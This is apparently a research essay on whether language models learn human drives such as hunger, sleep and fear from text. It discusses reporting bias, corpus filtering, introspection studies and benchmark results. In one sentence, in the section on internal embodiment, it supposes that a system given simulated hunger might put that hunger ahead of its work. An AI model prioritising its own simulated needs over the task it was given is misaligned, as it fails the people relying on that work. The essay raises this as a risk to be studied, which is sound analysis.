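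A page's hosting location is only a rough guide to where its writer lives, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. A Nigerian newspaper, for example, may well rent space in an American data centre. But foreign hosting is unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than three thousand to one. The people most likely to experience chronic hunger or war are also the least likely to have the time, electricity and internet connection to write about it. Much of the text about famine in a corpus was probably written by journalists and aid workers who were not going hungry themselves.

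American news has a similar gap. When Acisu compared coverage with deaths worldwide, malaria and tuberculosis received almost none.

Records of people's lives share this bias, which makes it hard to detect. The Würzburg students who wanted to eat were presumably feeling what Maslow called appetite. Even if their desires perfectly matched those in text written by similar people, both the records and the text could be missing what hunger is like for someone who can't get food.

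### What cleaning removes

Before training on web text, developers remove duplicates, spam and whatever they consider unsuitable, which usually includes a good deal of sexual content. The C4 dataset, for example, excludes every page that contained even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

According to figures in Dodge and colleagues, this rule cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. A rule like this is likely to remove a larger share of stories and memoirs than of product descriptions. A memoir with one explicit sentence would be removed entirely, including anything it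 said about being cold, tired or frightened.

Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist also disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including text in African American English and discussions of LGBTQ+ identities. The cleaned corpus therefore represented sex and attachment less accurately for some people than for others.

C4's other cleaning steps removed far more text than the blocklist, although they had nothing to do with sex. Together they reduced 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion. Among other things, they discarded lines of fewer than three words, lines without closing punctuation and pages of fewer than five sentences. A post that reads "so hungry" or "can't sleep" would fail all three rules. It is unknown whether such posts made up a noticeable part of the lost text, but people do mention their bodies in posts like these.

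Later corpora relied more on lists of websites than lists of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a filter based on about 3.7 million records of adult sites, from a collection that schools commonly use to control internet access. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one that blocked 4.6 million domains and also scored each web address by the words in it. Such filters would not remove a novel with a sex scene if it appeared on an ordinary site.

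Filters can remove a lot of harmless text. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that excluded sites where more than a very small share of pages named a dating site or contained a banned expression. The developers chose to block too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that their list includes many harmless sites. People may well have discussed how they met their partners on some of these sites.

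Cleaning therefore counteracts writers' tendency to dwell on sex, and only counting can show which effect is larger in a given corpus. No such filter targets food or sleep, so removing sexual text slightly raises the share of text about them. All four corpora date from 2024 or earlier, and the developers of today's leading models may clean their data quite differently.

### How to audit a corpus directly

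No published study appears to have measured how often a pretraining corpus presents each basic drive as a reason for what people do. The existing evidence comes from word lists, newspapers and surveys made for other purposes.

A direct audit would first need a better record of daily life. Researchers could repeat the Würzburg study but ask participants what they had just done and why, with fear, pain and safety among the possible reasons. They would need to recruit people who are poor, ill or in danger as well as students.

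For the text, researchers would draw random passages from each genre in the corpus and find every action that a person takes. Two people would then independently record whether the passage gives a reason for each action and, if so, which drive it involves. They should mark implied reasons separately, such as when someone who missed breakfast stops at a bakery. A language model could label more passages if the researchers checked a sample of its labels against human ones.

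The result for each drive would be a single ratio:

representation = share of explained actions in the text ÷ share of actions in life

Suppose hunger was the reason for 12% of the actions people reported in the survey, but for only 3% of the actions explained in the text. Its representation would be 0.25, meaning writers give hunger as a reason a quarter as often as survey respondents do. A value of 1 would mean the two percentages were equal, and violent threats would presumably score far above 1. With 5,000 explained actions, the margin of error on the 3% would be about half a percentage point. If writers explained only one action in twenty, the researchers would have to go through 100,000 actions to find 5,000 explained ones, so they would want a machine to help.

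The same audit could separate what writers omit from what developers remove. Dodge and colleagues released three versions of C4: one with almost no cleaning, one with all the cleaning except the blocklist, and the final corpus. If hunger's ratio was already 0.25 in the least cleaned version, writers' omissions would explain it. If the ratio fell from 0.5 to 0.25 between versions, the cleaning would have halved hunger's share of the explained actions by disproportionately removing passages that give hunger as a reason.

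The survey would be the hardest part to get right, because it would rely on people knowing why they acted and being willing to admit it. A man who snaps at a colleague because he is hungry may believe he did it because the colleague was annoying.

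## Motives that people hide or cannot report

A man who snaps at a colleague because he is hungry might not mention hunger when he describes the quarrel. He may think it too obvious to mention. He may know he was hungry but blame the colleague's careless work because that sounds like a better reason. Or he may not realise that hunger played any part.

If a man thought it too obvious to mention that hunger had made him irritable, a researcher could ask him about it, just as Kamath and colleagues got captioners to mention what was missing from a photograph. If he is hiding his hunger, he will probably repeat his excuse when asked, so the researcher would have to promise him anonymity or find out from someone else that he had skipped lunch. If he doesn't know that hunger affected him, even an honest answer will be wrong, and the researcher would have to compare people's tempers before and after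 meals.

When people leave out an obvious motive, the text has a gap, but when they hide a motive or fail to notice it, they usually give another reason instead. If someone blames a quarrel on careless work when the real motive was something else, a language model would learn that careless work caused the quarrel.

### Motives that people conceal

Wang, Tang and He (2025), in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, argue that language models lack good data on human drives such as survival, financial security and belonging. People may not want to disclose their real goals, their goals change over time, and many don't know what they want. Wang and colleagues doubt that a program trained to predict the next word could learn how motives lead to decisions, even with better data.

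They argue this but don't measure how often people hide their motives. One remedy they propose is adding diaries and other first-person writing about motives and fears. This could help with concealment, because people may confess things in a diary that they would never tell other people. But diarists can't write down motives they are unaware of, and they will probably still leave out routine things like eating breakfast.

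Simler and Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people hide selfish motives even from themselves, because it is easier to seem generous if you believe that you are. Arab News describes the result as an "introspective taboo". Reader's notes on the book from Book Summaries give an example from Hanson's research on healthcare. Patients consume far more medicine than their health requires, and they show little interest in whether some of the tests are any good. Hanson infers that medicine also has a social purpose, which he calls "conspicuous caring".

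But too much medicine could have other causes. A family that agrees to a hopeless operation on an elderly father may want to look devoted, but they may also be terrified of losing him, or they may trust the surgeon. The father may agree because he wants to live. Attachment and the wish to stay alive are basic drives, so a value learner that always looked for a hidden social motive could miss the drives that matter most here.

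Simler and Hanson write mainly about status and self-interest. Few people are ashamed of being thirsty or tired, so among the basic drives, concealment probably matters most for sex and fear. The participants in Würzburg had to report their desires to researchers, so the 4.6% for sex may be too low. A soldier who writes to his mother that the front is quiet may be hiding his fear.

People also write about each other, which limits how much anyone can hide. A friend may describe the soldier's shaking hands in a memoir, and novelists routinely give their characters motives the characters would deny. These writers can be unfair or mistaken, but they have less reason to protect the person they describe than that person does. A corpus that includes their writing will contain many motives that people concealed.

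### What people don't know about their own reasons

The classic evidence that people misjudge their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passersby in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

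Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments on fear and pain, which bear more directly on survival than stockings do. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but not when a snake appeared. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats. Yet when the researchers asked the participants how much they feared snakes, their answers showed no sign of the change.

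Nisbett and Wilson found only two studies of this kind that reported the correlation between people's statements about their motives and their behaviour. It was nil in both. Three other researchers sent them unpublished figures, which were also close to zero. But a correlation near zero can come from a crude question as well as from poor self-knowledge, because someone may feel slightly braver and still tick the same box.

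Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own minds, so their answers will be correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Hunger is a plausible cause of going to a bakery, but most people wouldn't think of it as a cause of judging a colleague's work harshly. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, text should be fairly reliable about why people eat and sleep, but much less reliable about how hunger and tiredness affect everything else they do.

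They also admit to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), tested a more ordinary kind of decision. They gave people in the United States 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the same thing from the participants' choices.

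The average correlation between the reports and the estimates was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For films instead of homes, it was 0.57. Morris and colleagues report that 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. The researchers also showed the choices to other people and paid them to guess the weights accurately, but these observers did worse than the choosers. This suggests that the choosers knew something about their reasons that they could not have worked out from their behaviour alone.

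The homes study made self-knowledge easier than it often is in life. Participants knew from the start that they should notice how they were choosing, and they later had a list of features to rate. None of these features was a state of their own bodies. A hungry participant might have given extra weight to the kitchen and reported this correctly, without realising that hunger was the reason. The study shows that people can often report what they weighed, but it doesn't test whether they know what influenced the weights.

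*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stockings study, makes a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper who doesn't know that position influenced her hasn't failed at introspection. But a value learner that has to predict when people will lose their tempers still needs the cause.

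### Goals the body cannot put into words

People may have no introspective access to some of their body's goals. In a 2022 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that AI systems should respect what he calls body values, goals built into the body that the person may be unable to state.

Miller argues that a thermostat can have a goal, to keep a house within a certain temperature range, without feeling anything. If the thermostat has a goal, then so do the many similar mechanisms in the human body that keep its temperature, blood sugar and fluid balance steady, a process known as homeostasis.

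Miller next argues that people are unaware of most of these mechanisms. If people naturally knew how their hormones and immune defences work, nobody would have needed to dissect corpses or run experiments to find out. Asking people therefore can't reveal what these mechanisms are for. A pregnant woman can't describe what her placenta is doing, although the outcome may matter enormously to her. Miller concludes that AI systems would have to learn body values from biology and medicine. If that takes longer than building human-level AI, he thinks developers should wait.

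Miller doesn't think the body's goals should always override what a person says they want. In one example, a teenager with anorexia tells her AI assistant that she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her body is sending signals that she may soon die. Miller suggests that the assistant might need to take her body's goals into account. In another, someone with a terminal disease and severe chronic pain wants to die, but their body is still working to keep them alive. Here Miller says we might want medical AI to honour the person's advance instructions.

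Both the teenager and the patient have a bodily drive to survive, so that drive can't explain why the assistant should encourage the teenager to eat but respect the patient's refusal of treatment. The reason has to be something else, such as a judgment that anorexia has distorted what the teenager wants, while the patient has thought clearly. The patient wants to die because of the pain, and avoiding pain is also a basic drive, so the patient's case isn't simply a conflict between brain and body.

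An obvious objection is that a thermostat's set point isn't a value, because nothing goes badly for the thermostat when the house is cold. The same seems true of some of the body's goals. After a kidney transplant, the patient's immune system attacks the new organ, and doctors give drugs to stop it. The drugs' harms include a higher risk of infection, but nobody counts the immune system's failure to destroy the kidney among them. Miller has mixed intuitions about whether bodies literally have values. In an informal poll of his Twitter followers, 35% thought bodies do and 40% thought they don't.

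His practical argument doesn't depend on whether the body has values of its own, though. The transplant patient wants to live, which requires things he may know nothing about, such as the right level of potassium in his blood. We can treat body values as facts about what people's basic drives require. A system designed to keep him alive would then have a reason to learn about potassium.

The other objection is that medical writing describes the body at length. Miller is right that organs can't be interviewed, but pretraining corpora also include what researchers learned from dissections and experiments. A language model trained on their work could easily give a more detailed account of the placenta than most pregnant women could. Reporting bias should be less of a problem for body values than for ordinary hunger, because medical writers can't assume that their readers already know how a kidney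 works.

Medical writing can't include what nobody has discovered yet. Miller points out that doctors did not understand the importance of the body's microbes until after the 1980s, when Barry Marshall showed that bacteria can cause stomach ulcers. Textbooks also can't include the teenager's potassium level this morning, which someone would have to measure with a blood test or a sensor.

### Knowing about a feeling without having it

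A model could learn from medical text what starvation does to the heart without learning what hunger feels like. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a serious limitation. They say models lack "internal embodiment", the continuous modelling of a system's own internal state. In animals, this includes sensing hunger or heat and acting to keep the body within safe limits.

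Kadambi and colleagues consider signals from inside the body fundamentally different from sights and sounds, because an animal must keep its temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range to survive. They argue that people also use experience of their own bodies to understand others. They propose giving AI systems simulated energy levels and temperatures, then testing whether the systems rest or look for "food" when they need to, even if this interferes with a task.

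The evidence that models need internal states such as hunger is still thin. Kadambi and colleagues show that several models fail to recognise a human figure made of dots when the image is rotated 20 degrees, but this is a test of vision. They also cite work in which simple artificial agents helped each other only when one agent's internal state affected the other's. Those agents weren't language models, and Kadambi and colleagues say that nobody has yet given language models internal embodiment in the biological sense. Building such a system also carries the risk that it would put its own simulated hunger ahead of its work.

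It is easier to test whether text alone gives models an accurate idea of bodily experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 English words. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body, or through actions with body parts such as the hands or mouth. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. At first, the models responded to questions about bodily experience with statements that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

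Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

The ratings of sensations inside the body are the most relevant to basic drives. "Hungry" and "breath" were among the sample words at the start of every list of sensory ratings. GPT-4's shortfall on internal sensations was only 0.11 standard deviations, while those of the other three models ranged from 1.84 to 4.06. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that such training was associated with better ratings for vision and related qualities. But Gemini had also trained on images and had the largest shortfall for internal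 sensations, so image training can't fully explain GPT-4's result.

These models date from 2023. GPT-4's result already suggests that a model without a body can learn which words people associate with bodily feelings, but it doesn't show that the model will mention those feelings unprompted. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested this in 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into categories such as physical experience, internal states and emotions, and associations with other words.

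Models gave far fewer answers about internal states and emotions than people did, and far more word associations. The researchers also measured whether models and people used each kind of answer for the same nouns. The best model's correlation with people was only about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories gave similar correlations, 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people. Yet when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, sensation and similar qualities, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.87.

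Larger models gave better ratings but were not reliably better at the open-ended task. Base models did somewhat better at it than post-trained models, so what people leave out of text can't fully explain the gap. The experiments used abstract nouns such as "justice" and didn't test explanations of why people act, so they are indirect evidence about motives. Still, they suggest a problem for value learning, since a model may answer well when asked how hunger feels but fail to bring up hunger when it matters.

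### What a description of hunger can convey

A written description can convey what causes hunger, how it changes over a day without food, and how it affects concentration and temper. It can also convey how strong hunger is by describing what people give up to satisfy it. Even a reader who has never missed a meal learns something important about a woman's hunger from reading that she sold her wedding ring for bread.

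A description of hunger can't make the reader hungry. If someone has never felt anything like hunger, comparing it to thirst or pain won't help much unless they have felt those. More text would not obviously change this, because the reader lacks an experience rather than a fact that writers left out.

Giving a drive such as hunger the right weight doesn't seem to require having ever felt it. An obstetrician who has never given birth, for example, can learn when to offer pain relief by listening to patients and watching what they choose. A value learner could use the same kinds of evidence.

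One practical advantage of experience is that it can remind people of needs nobody has mentioned. Someone planning a ten-hour training day may notice that it has no lunch break because she imagines getting hungry herself. A system without a body would need another way to notice, such as checking every plan for food, rest and safety, even when the instructions don't mention them.

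## How language models recover what text leaves unsaid

The third premise is that language models learn what people are like from what text reports. They can learn this from what writers assume as well as from what they state outright. Hardly anyone writes that people sleep every night, so a model that learned only from outright statements should have very little information about sleep. But writers constantly rely on this fact, and many of their sentences would be pointless if it were false.

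### The traces that unstated facts leave

One of the examples in Gordon and Van Durme is "I hadn't slept in days." The speaker doesn't say how often people normally sleep. But people complain about a gap like this only if it is longer than usual, and "days" shows roughly how long is too long. If people slept once a month, a few days without sleep wouldn't be worth mentioning. A reader who knew nothing about people could therefore work out that they normally sleep at least once a day.

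The inference applies only to people who do the activity in question. Someone who says "I hadn't written a book in years" probably used to write one every few years, but most people never write any. A single sentence can't show whether everyone sleeps or only some people do, but thousands of sentences can, because nurses, soldiers and children all complain about lack of sleep, while only authors complain about not having written a book.

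Gordon and Van Durme describe several kinds of sentence that reveal what their writers take for granted. The examples below apply this idea to hunger and fear.

| Kind of trace | Example | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "I'll finish this after lunch." | People normally eat in the middle of the day |
| Unusual gap | "She hadn't eaten since breakfast." | People normally eat again within hours |
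| Disappointed expectation | "He hadn't eaten for two days, but he pushed the plate away." | People who have gone without food usually accept it |
| Disappointed expectation | "The dog growled, but the girl went on stroking it." | A growling dog usually makes people back off |
| Implicit denial | "He was a soldier with no fear of dying." | Soldiers usually fear dying |

Some traces also indicate how strong a drive is. A novelist who writes "She was so absorbed in the letters that she forgot to eat" uses a missed meal to show how absorbed the woman was, which works only if hunger normally interrupts people.

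Other traces are much less informative. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but not what colour they usually are. Traces can also have the same bias as ordinary statements. Gordon and Van Durme point out that writers still refer to a "plane that crashed" more often than to a "plane that landed". Sentences of the right form are also scarce, which, according to Shwartz and Choi, limited an earlier attempt to collect general rules from disappointed expectations.

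### Why prediction rewards a model for using them

A program that searches text for traces of unstated information finds only the sentence patterns its designers thought of. A language model isn't limited to those patterns, because it can learn any regularity that helps it predict the next word.

Training a language model reduces a penalty calculated for each word in the training text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. In the sentence "I hadn't slept in days," the penalty for "days" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 3.00 if the model gave it only 5%.

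A model could reduce this particular penalty by memorising the phrase, but information about how often people sleep also helps it predict what comes after "The baby woke every hour, so by morning both parents were" or "After his second night shift in a row, he nearly drove". A general link between missed sleep and exhaustion helps even with sentences the model has never encountered, which a memorised phrase does not. Training therefore favours the general link, although experiments are needed to show how far a given model has learned it.

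The same penalty also pushes a model to reproduce writers' choice of subject. If writers complete "The person was" with "murdered" more often than with "breathing", a model should too, even if it has perfect information about how rare murder is. A high score for murder therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has the facts wrong, and the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

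### Early experiments, 2020 to 2022

The first experiments used models tiny by today's standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Shwartz and Choi tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with templates such as "The person is ___" and recorded how strongly each model favoured words for 20 actions and events. They compared these scores with real lifetime frequencies and with counts from web text.

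In the text, being murdered scored 8.5 times as high as breathing. The ratio fell to 4.6 in GPT-2 and 2.5 in BERT, but rose to 9.7 in RoBERTa. GPT-2 and BERT were therefore closer to the real ratio than the text was, but still far from it, since people take about 150 billion breaths for every murder. BERT also gave eating about twice the share it had in the text.

Overall, however, all three models were further from real life than the text was. Shwartz and Choi measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions match. The divergence from real life was 2.94 for the text, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. RoBERTa gave getting married 23% of its total score, compared with 0.5% in the text. They conclude that models can supply facts nobody stated but also exaggerate rare and newsworthy events. They acknowledge, though, that such scores aren't really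 estimates of frequency, and a template like "The person is ___" mostly tests what writers would put there.

The researchers also tested whether models could use sentences in which an expected result fails to happen. In one question, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model has to choose whether she loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. The researchers first had the models score each answer in sentences such as "As a result, she lost her appetite". They then added sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", which sound natural only if losing her appetite was the expected result.

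The additions usually made the models less accurate. The best model's accuracy fell from 61% to 60%. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 55%. One model favoured a statement that a cook had run out of onions and, surprisingly, his eyes "did not water", even though a lack of onions makes dry eyes more likely. It had linked onions to watering eyes but was insensitive to "not". A model like this would also learn the wrong lesson from "He hadn't eaten for two days, but he pushed the plate away."

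Colour allows a cleaner test, because researchers can ask people for the right answer. *The World of an Octopus* used crowd workers' ratings of how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. It tested 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT on sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings, depending on the type of object, but about 0.63 with counts of phrases such as "green banana" in Google's collection of books. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, no model gave the right colour more often than the counts did. These results are close to what the third premise predicts.

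A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* repeated the test with much larger models, as measured by their number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers had the models complete "It is known that most bananas have the color", and in some runs the prompt began with a few examples with answers. The table shows results for two model families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, when the prompt included five examples.

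| Model | Parameters, billions | Right colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts alone | none | 36% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 0.35 | 21% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | about 6.7 | 42% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 | 63% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 | 44% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 | 58% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, largest | 540 | 65% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

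Larger GPT-3 models at first matched both people and the text more closely. The largest model then matched people much better, but matched the text no better. For objects with one typical colour, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 44% for the text counts. Writers have the least reason to state these colours, so a model that merely repeated common phrases should have done badly on them.

The result has two weaknesses. The counts covered only phrases of two or three words, so the models may have learned from longer passages that state an object's usual colour. The counts also came from Google Books, not the models' own training text. The researchers doubt that a difference between corpora could explain accuracy of about 80%, but they accept that memorising longer passages might explain part of the improvement.

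The prompt also made a large difference. With no examples, the largest PaLM model named the right colour for only 43% of objects, and a single example raised this to 64%. One example can hardly teach a model the colours of 521 objects, so the model must already have had most of the information. The example presumably showed it what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

Events are more closely related to motives than colours are. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested which sentence in a pair five models rated as more probable. In most of the pairs about a person and an object, one sentence described something impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher" instead of "The teacher bought the laptop". The models rated the sensible version as more probable in 93% to 98% of these pairs.

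The models did worse when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They preferred the likelier version in 74% to 84% of these pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and people's ratings favoured the likelier version in 95%. Larger models did better, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did not reach the human level. People's ratings of the two versions were also much closer together than in pairs where one event was impossible, so some of these pairs were harder for people too.

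### Tests since 2025

Some of the errors in these experiments may have come from the method of scoring sentences. A sentence's probability depends on its length and how common its words are, among other things, as well as on whether the event could happen. Two studies from 2025 examine this problem using events that writers almost never have reason to describe.

For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases ranging from the ordinary to the nonsensical, such as washing your hair with shampoo, detergent, a rainbow or applause. Language models of up to 70 billion parameters assigned the phrases probabilities that clearly separated the four types of event and predicted how likely people thought each event was. A strong older, non-neural model could do neither, so the newer models had learned something about rare events that the older one had not.

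In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internal representations instead of relying on the probabilities. A model represents each sentence it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for pairs of sentences, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event, subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They then used the average difference to sort sentences from other datasets, including the one from Kauf and colleagues.

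In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method sorted the sentences at least as well as their probabilities did, and sometimes much better, but it was less reliable in smaller models. A model can therefore contain information about what is likely that doesn't show in its choice of words. Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that changing these numbers changes what a model writes, which suggests that the model uses the information. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, so the result is not direct evidence about today's leading systems.

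Models can still copy writers' habits. When writers describe people, they tend to mention whatever they consider out of the ordinary. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) tests models for this habit using 28,500 web sentences containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man". It inserts words such as "Asian" or "straight" and measures how much less expected the sentence becomes. The paper tests three older models with words for race, and three newer ones, versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, with words for sexuality and gender identity.

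All six models gave such words a higher probability, on average, in sentences about women than in sentences about men. The researchers found the same pattern in a 20-billion-word collection of online news, where "Black" came before 1.6% of uses of "woman", 1.3% of uses of "man" and 0.4% of uses of "person". The models had learned whose race writers tend to mention, which is separate from how many people of each race there are. A model may still get those numbers right if someone asks directly.

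The same distinction applies to basic drives. A model that writes stories as novelists do will leave out most of its characters' meals, but it may still answer correctly when asked how often people eat. Researchers could add "hungry", "tired" and "frightened" to MARB. The results would show when models predict that writers will mention these states, but not how much importance the models give them.

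A model may fail to use an unstated fact even when a task depends on it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In its opening example, someone wants their car washed at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. Versions of Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance was short. They overlooked that the car has to be there too, which most people wouldn't think to mention.

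The full test has 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests also contain numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases. It missed the problem in 31.1%, and in 13.5% it recognised the problem but went along with the request. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Models did worse when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

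These figures greatly overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed and then kept the most effective ones. In more informative follow-up tests, Wu and colleagues took cases in which models had recognised a problem but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The models could often supply it. Changing the instructions also removed much of the failure without any retraining. These results suggest that many failures occur because models don't apply a fact they have, although the tests provide less evidence about cases in which a model never noticed the problem.

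### Whether images fill the gaps

If people don't write down what they can all see, training on images should help, and for colour it did. *The World of an Octopus* also tested CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. For each model, the study trained a small program on 311 of the objects to read colours from the model's internal numbers, then tested it on the other objects. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and about 0.55 for the best text-only models.

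*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material, size and which objects appear together. Models trained on images again did better than text-only models, but still showed reporting bias. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but even these were far smaller than the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, where most of the improvement on colour appeared.

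More recent work by Kamath and colleagues shows a limit to how much images can help. They tested whether models could match pictures to captions that involved position, number, absence, or what happens before and after an event, all of which caption writers usually leave out. Open models trailed people by an average of 54 percentage points. Across 32 versions of CLIP, more training data and more parameters hardly helped, except with counting. Even there, matching people would have taken several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages made the results worse in three of the four tests, so speakers of other languages probably omit the same things.

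The training material differed from that behind the colour result, which may explain why the two results look like opposites. A picture may show a cat to the left of a dog, but nothing in the caption "a cat and a dog" links that position to the word "left". A long article about bananas, by contrast, may mention ripening, peeling and yellow skins. Scale therefore seems to help much more when unstated facts leave enough traces in the training data than when they leave almost none.

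Leading commercial models did much better on some of these tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on position and 97% on "before" and "after", but only 65% on absence, where guessing would score 25%. The developers haven't published the training data for these models, so it isn't clear whether size or better captions made the difference. Kamath and colleagues did find that extra training in which 39% of the examples involved counting raised an open model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of extra training with few such examples raised it only to 50.7%.

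For basic drives, images would probably help a model learn what people do more than why they do it. A photograph of a woman in a bakery can show that she is buying bread, but not whether she is hungry or buying it for someone else.

### From colours to motives

The third premise is therefore too strong for plain facts. Large models trained on text can recover facts that writers rarely state, and they are not limited to repeating the most common phrases. It would be surprising if a current model did not encode the fact that people need to eat and sleep.

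Judging how much these needs matter is harder. People agree that carrots are orange, and a researcher can check, but there is no such agreement about why a man left a party, and he may not be sure himself whether he was tired or bored. People also differ in how much they will give up for sleep. A student may stay awake all night to finish an essay, while the parent of a newborn might turn down a free holiday for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. No single measure of sleep's importance would be right for both. Kauf and colleagues found that models did worst where people's own judgments were less clear-cut, so models may also do poorly here.

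Traces also reflect what writers believe, which may be false. "He went out with wet hair and didn't even catch a cold" implies that wet hair usually causes colds. A model could learn from many such sentences that people expect this, but it would need medical writing to learn that they are wrong. This problem is especially likely with motives. If most people don't realise that hunger makes them harsher critics, nobody will write "He had skipped lunch, but he was still fair about her work." Even a large effect would then leave no trace of this kind, and a model could learn about it only from someone who had studied it.

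A model can infer from "I hadn't slept in days" that people normally sleep every day, but how often people do something is weak evidence of how much it matters to them. They also blink thousands of times a day without caring about it. To learn how much sleep matters, a model needs evidence of what people give up for it. As with famine and ordinary meals, text probably contains more of this evidence from extreme situations, such as a prisoner who confesses so that his interrogators will let him sleep, than from everyday ones, such as a guest who leaves a good party early to get enough sleep.

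A model could also have the right information and still fail to use it. Suppose a hospital manager asks for the cheapest possible rota and lists wages, shift lengths and staff numbers. The model might produce a rota that leaves a nurse six hours between shifts, even if it would correctly say, when asked directly, that adults need at least seven hours of sleep. The car wash experiment suggests that a request full of numbers makes this kind of mistake more likely, although none of its published examples concern a person's need for rest. A researcher could test for the mistake by asking a model about a need directly, and also giving it a task that depends on the same need without mentioning it.

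## How accurately models judge why people act

The test of motives by Yong and colleagues checks the third premise on the drives themselves. It has 200 scenarios, each with three multiple-choice questions. The first describes what a person did and asks why. The second gives the person's motive and asks what they will do. The third gives only the situation and asks for both. Each question has six answer choices, and a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all three correctly, so random guessing would score less than 1%.

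Yong and colleagues tested 29 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate at 80.9%. They also reported how accurate ten of the stronger models were on each level of Maslow's hierarchy.

| Need | Average of ten models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 78.9% | 85.8% |
| Safety | 77.0% | 83.2% |
| Love and belonging | 68.3% | 77.3% |
| Esteem | 70.1% | 80.0% |
| Self-actualization | 76.5% | 82.8% |

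On average, the models scored highest on physiological needs, and all ten scored higher on those than on love and belonging. If models were weak on whatever writers leave out, they should have scored lowest on bodily needs. But the lead over self-actualization is small, and three of the ten models scored higher on self-actualization. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that models have no special trouble with bodily needs than that they understand those needs best.

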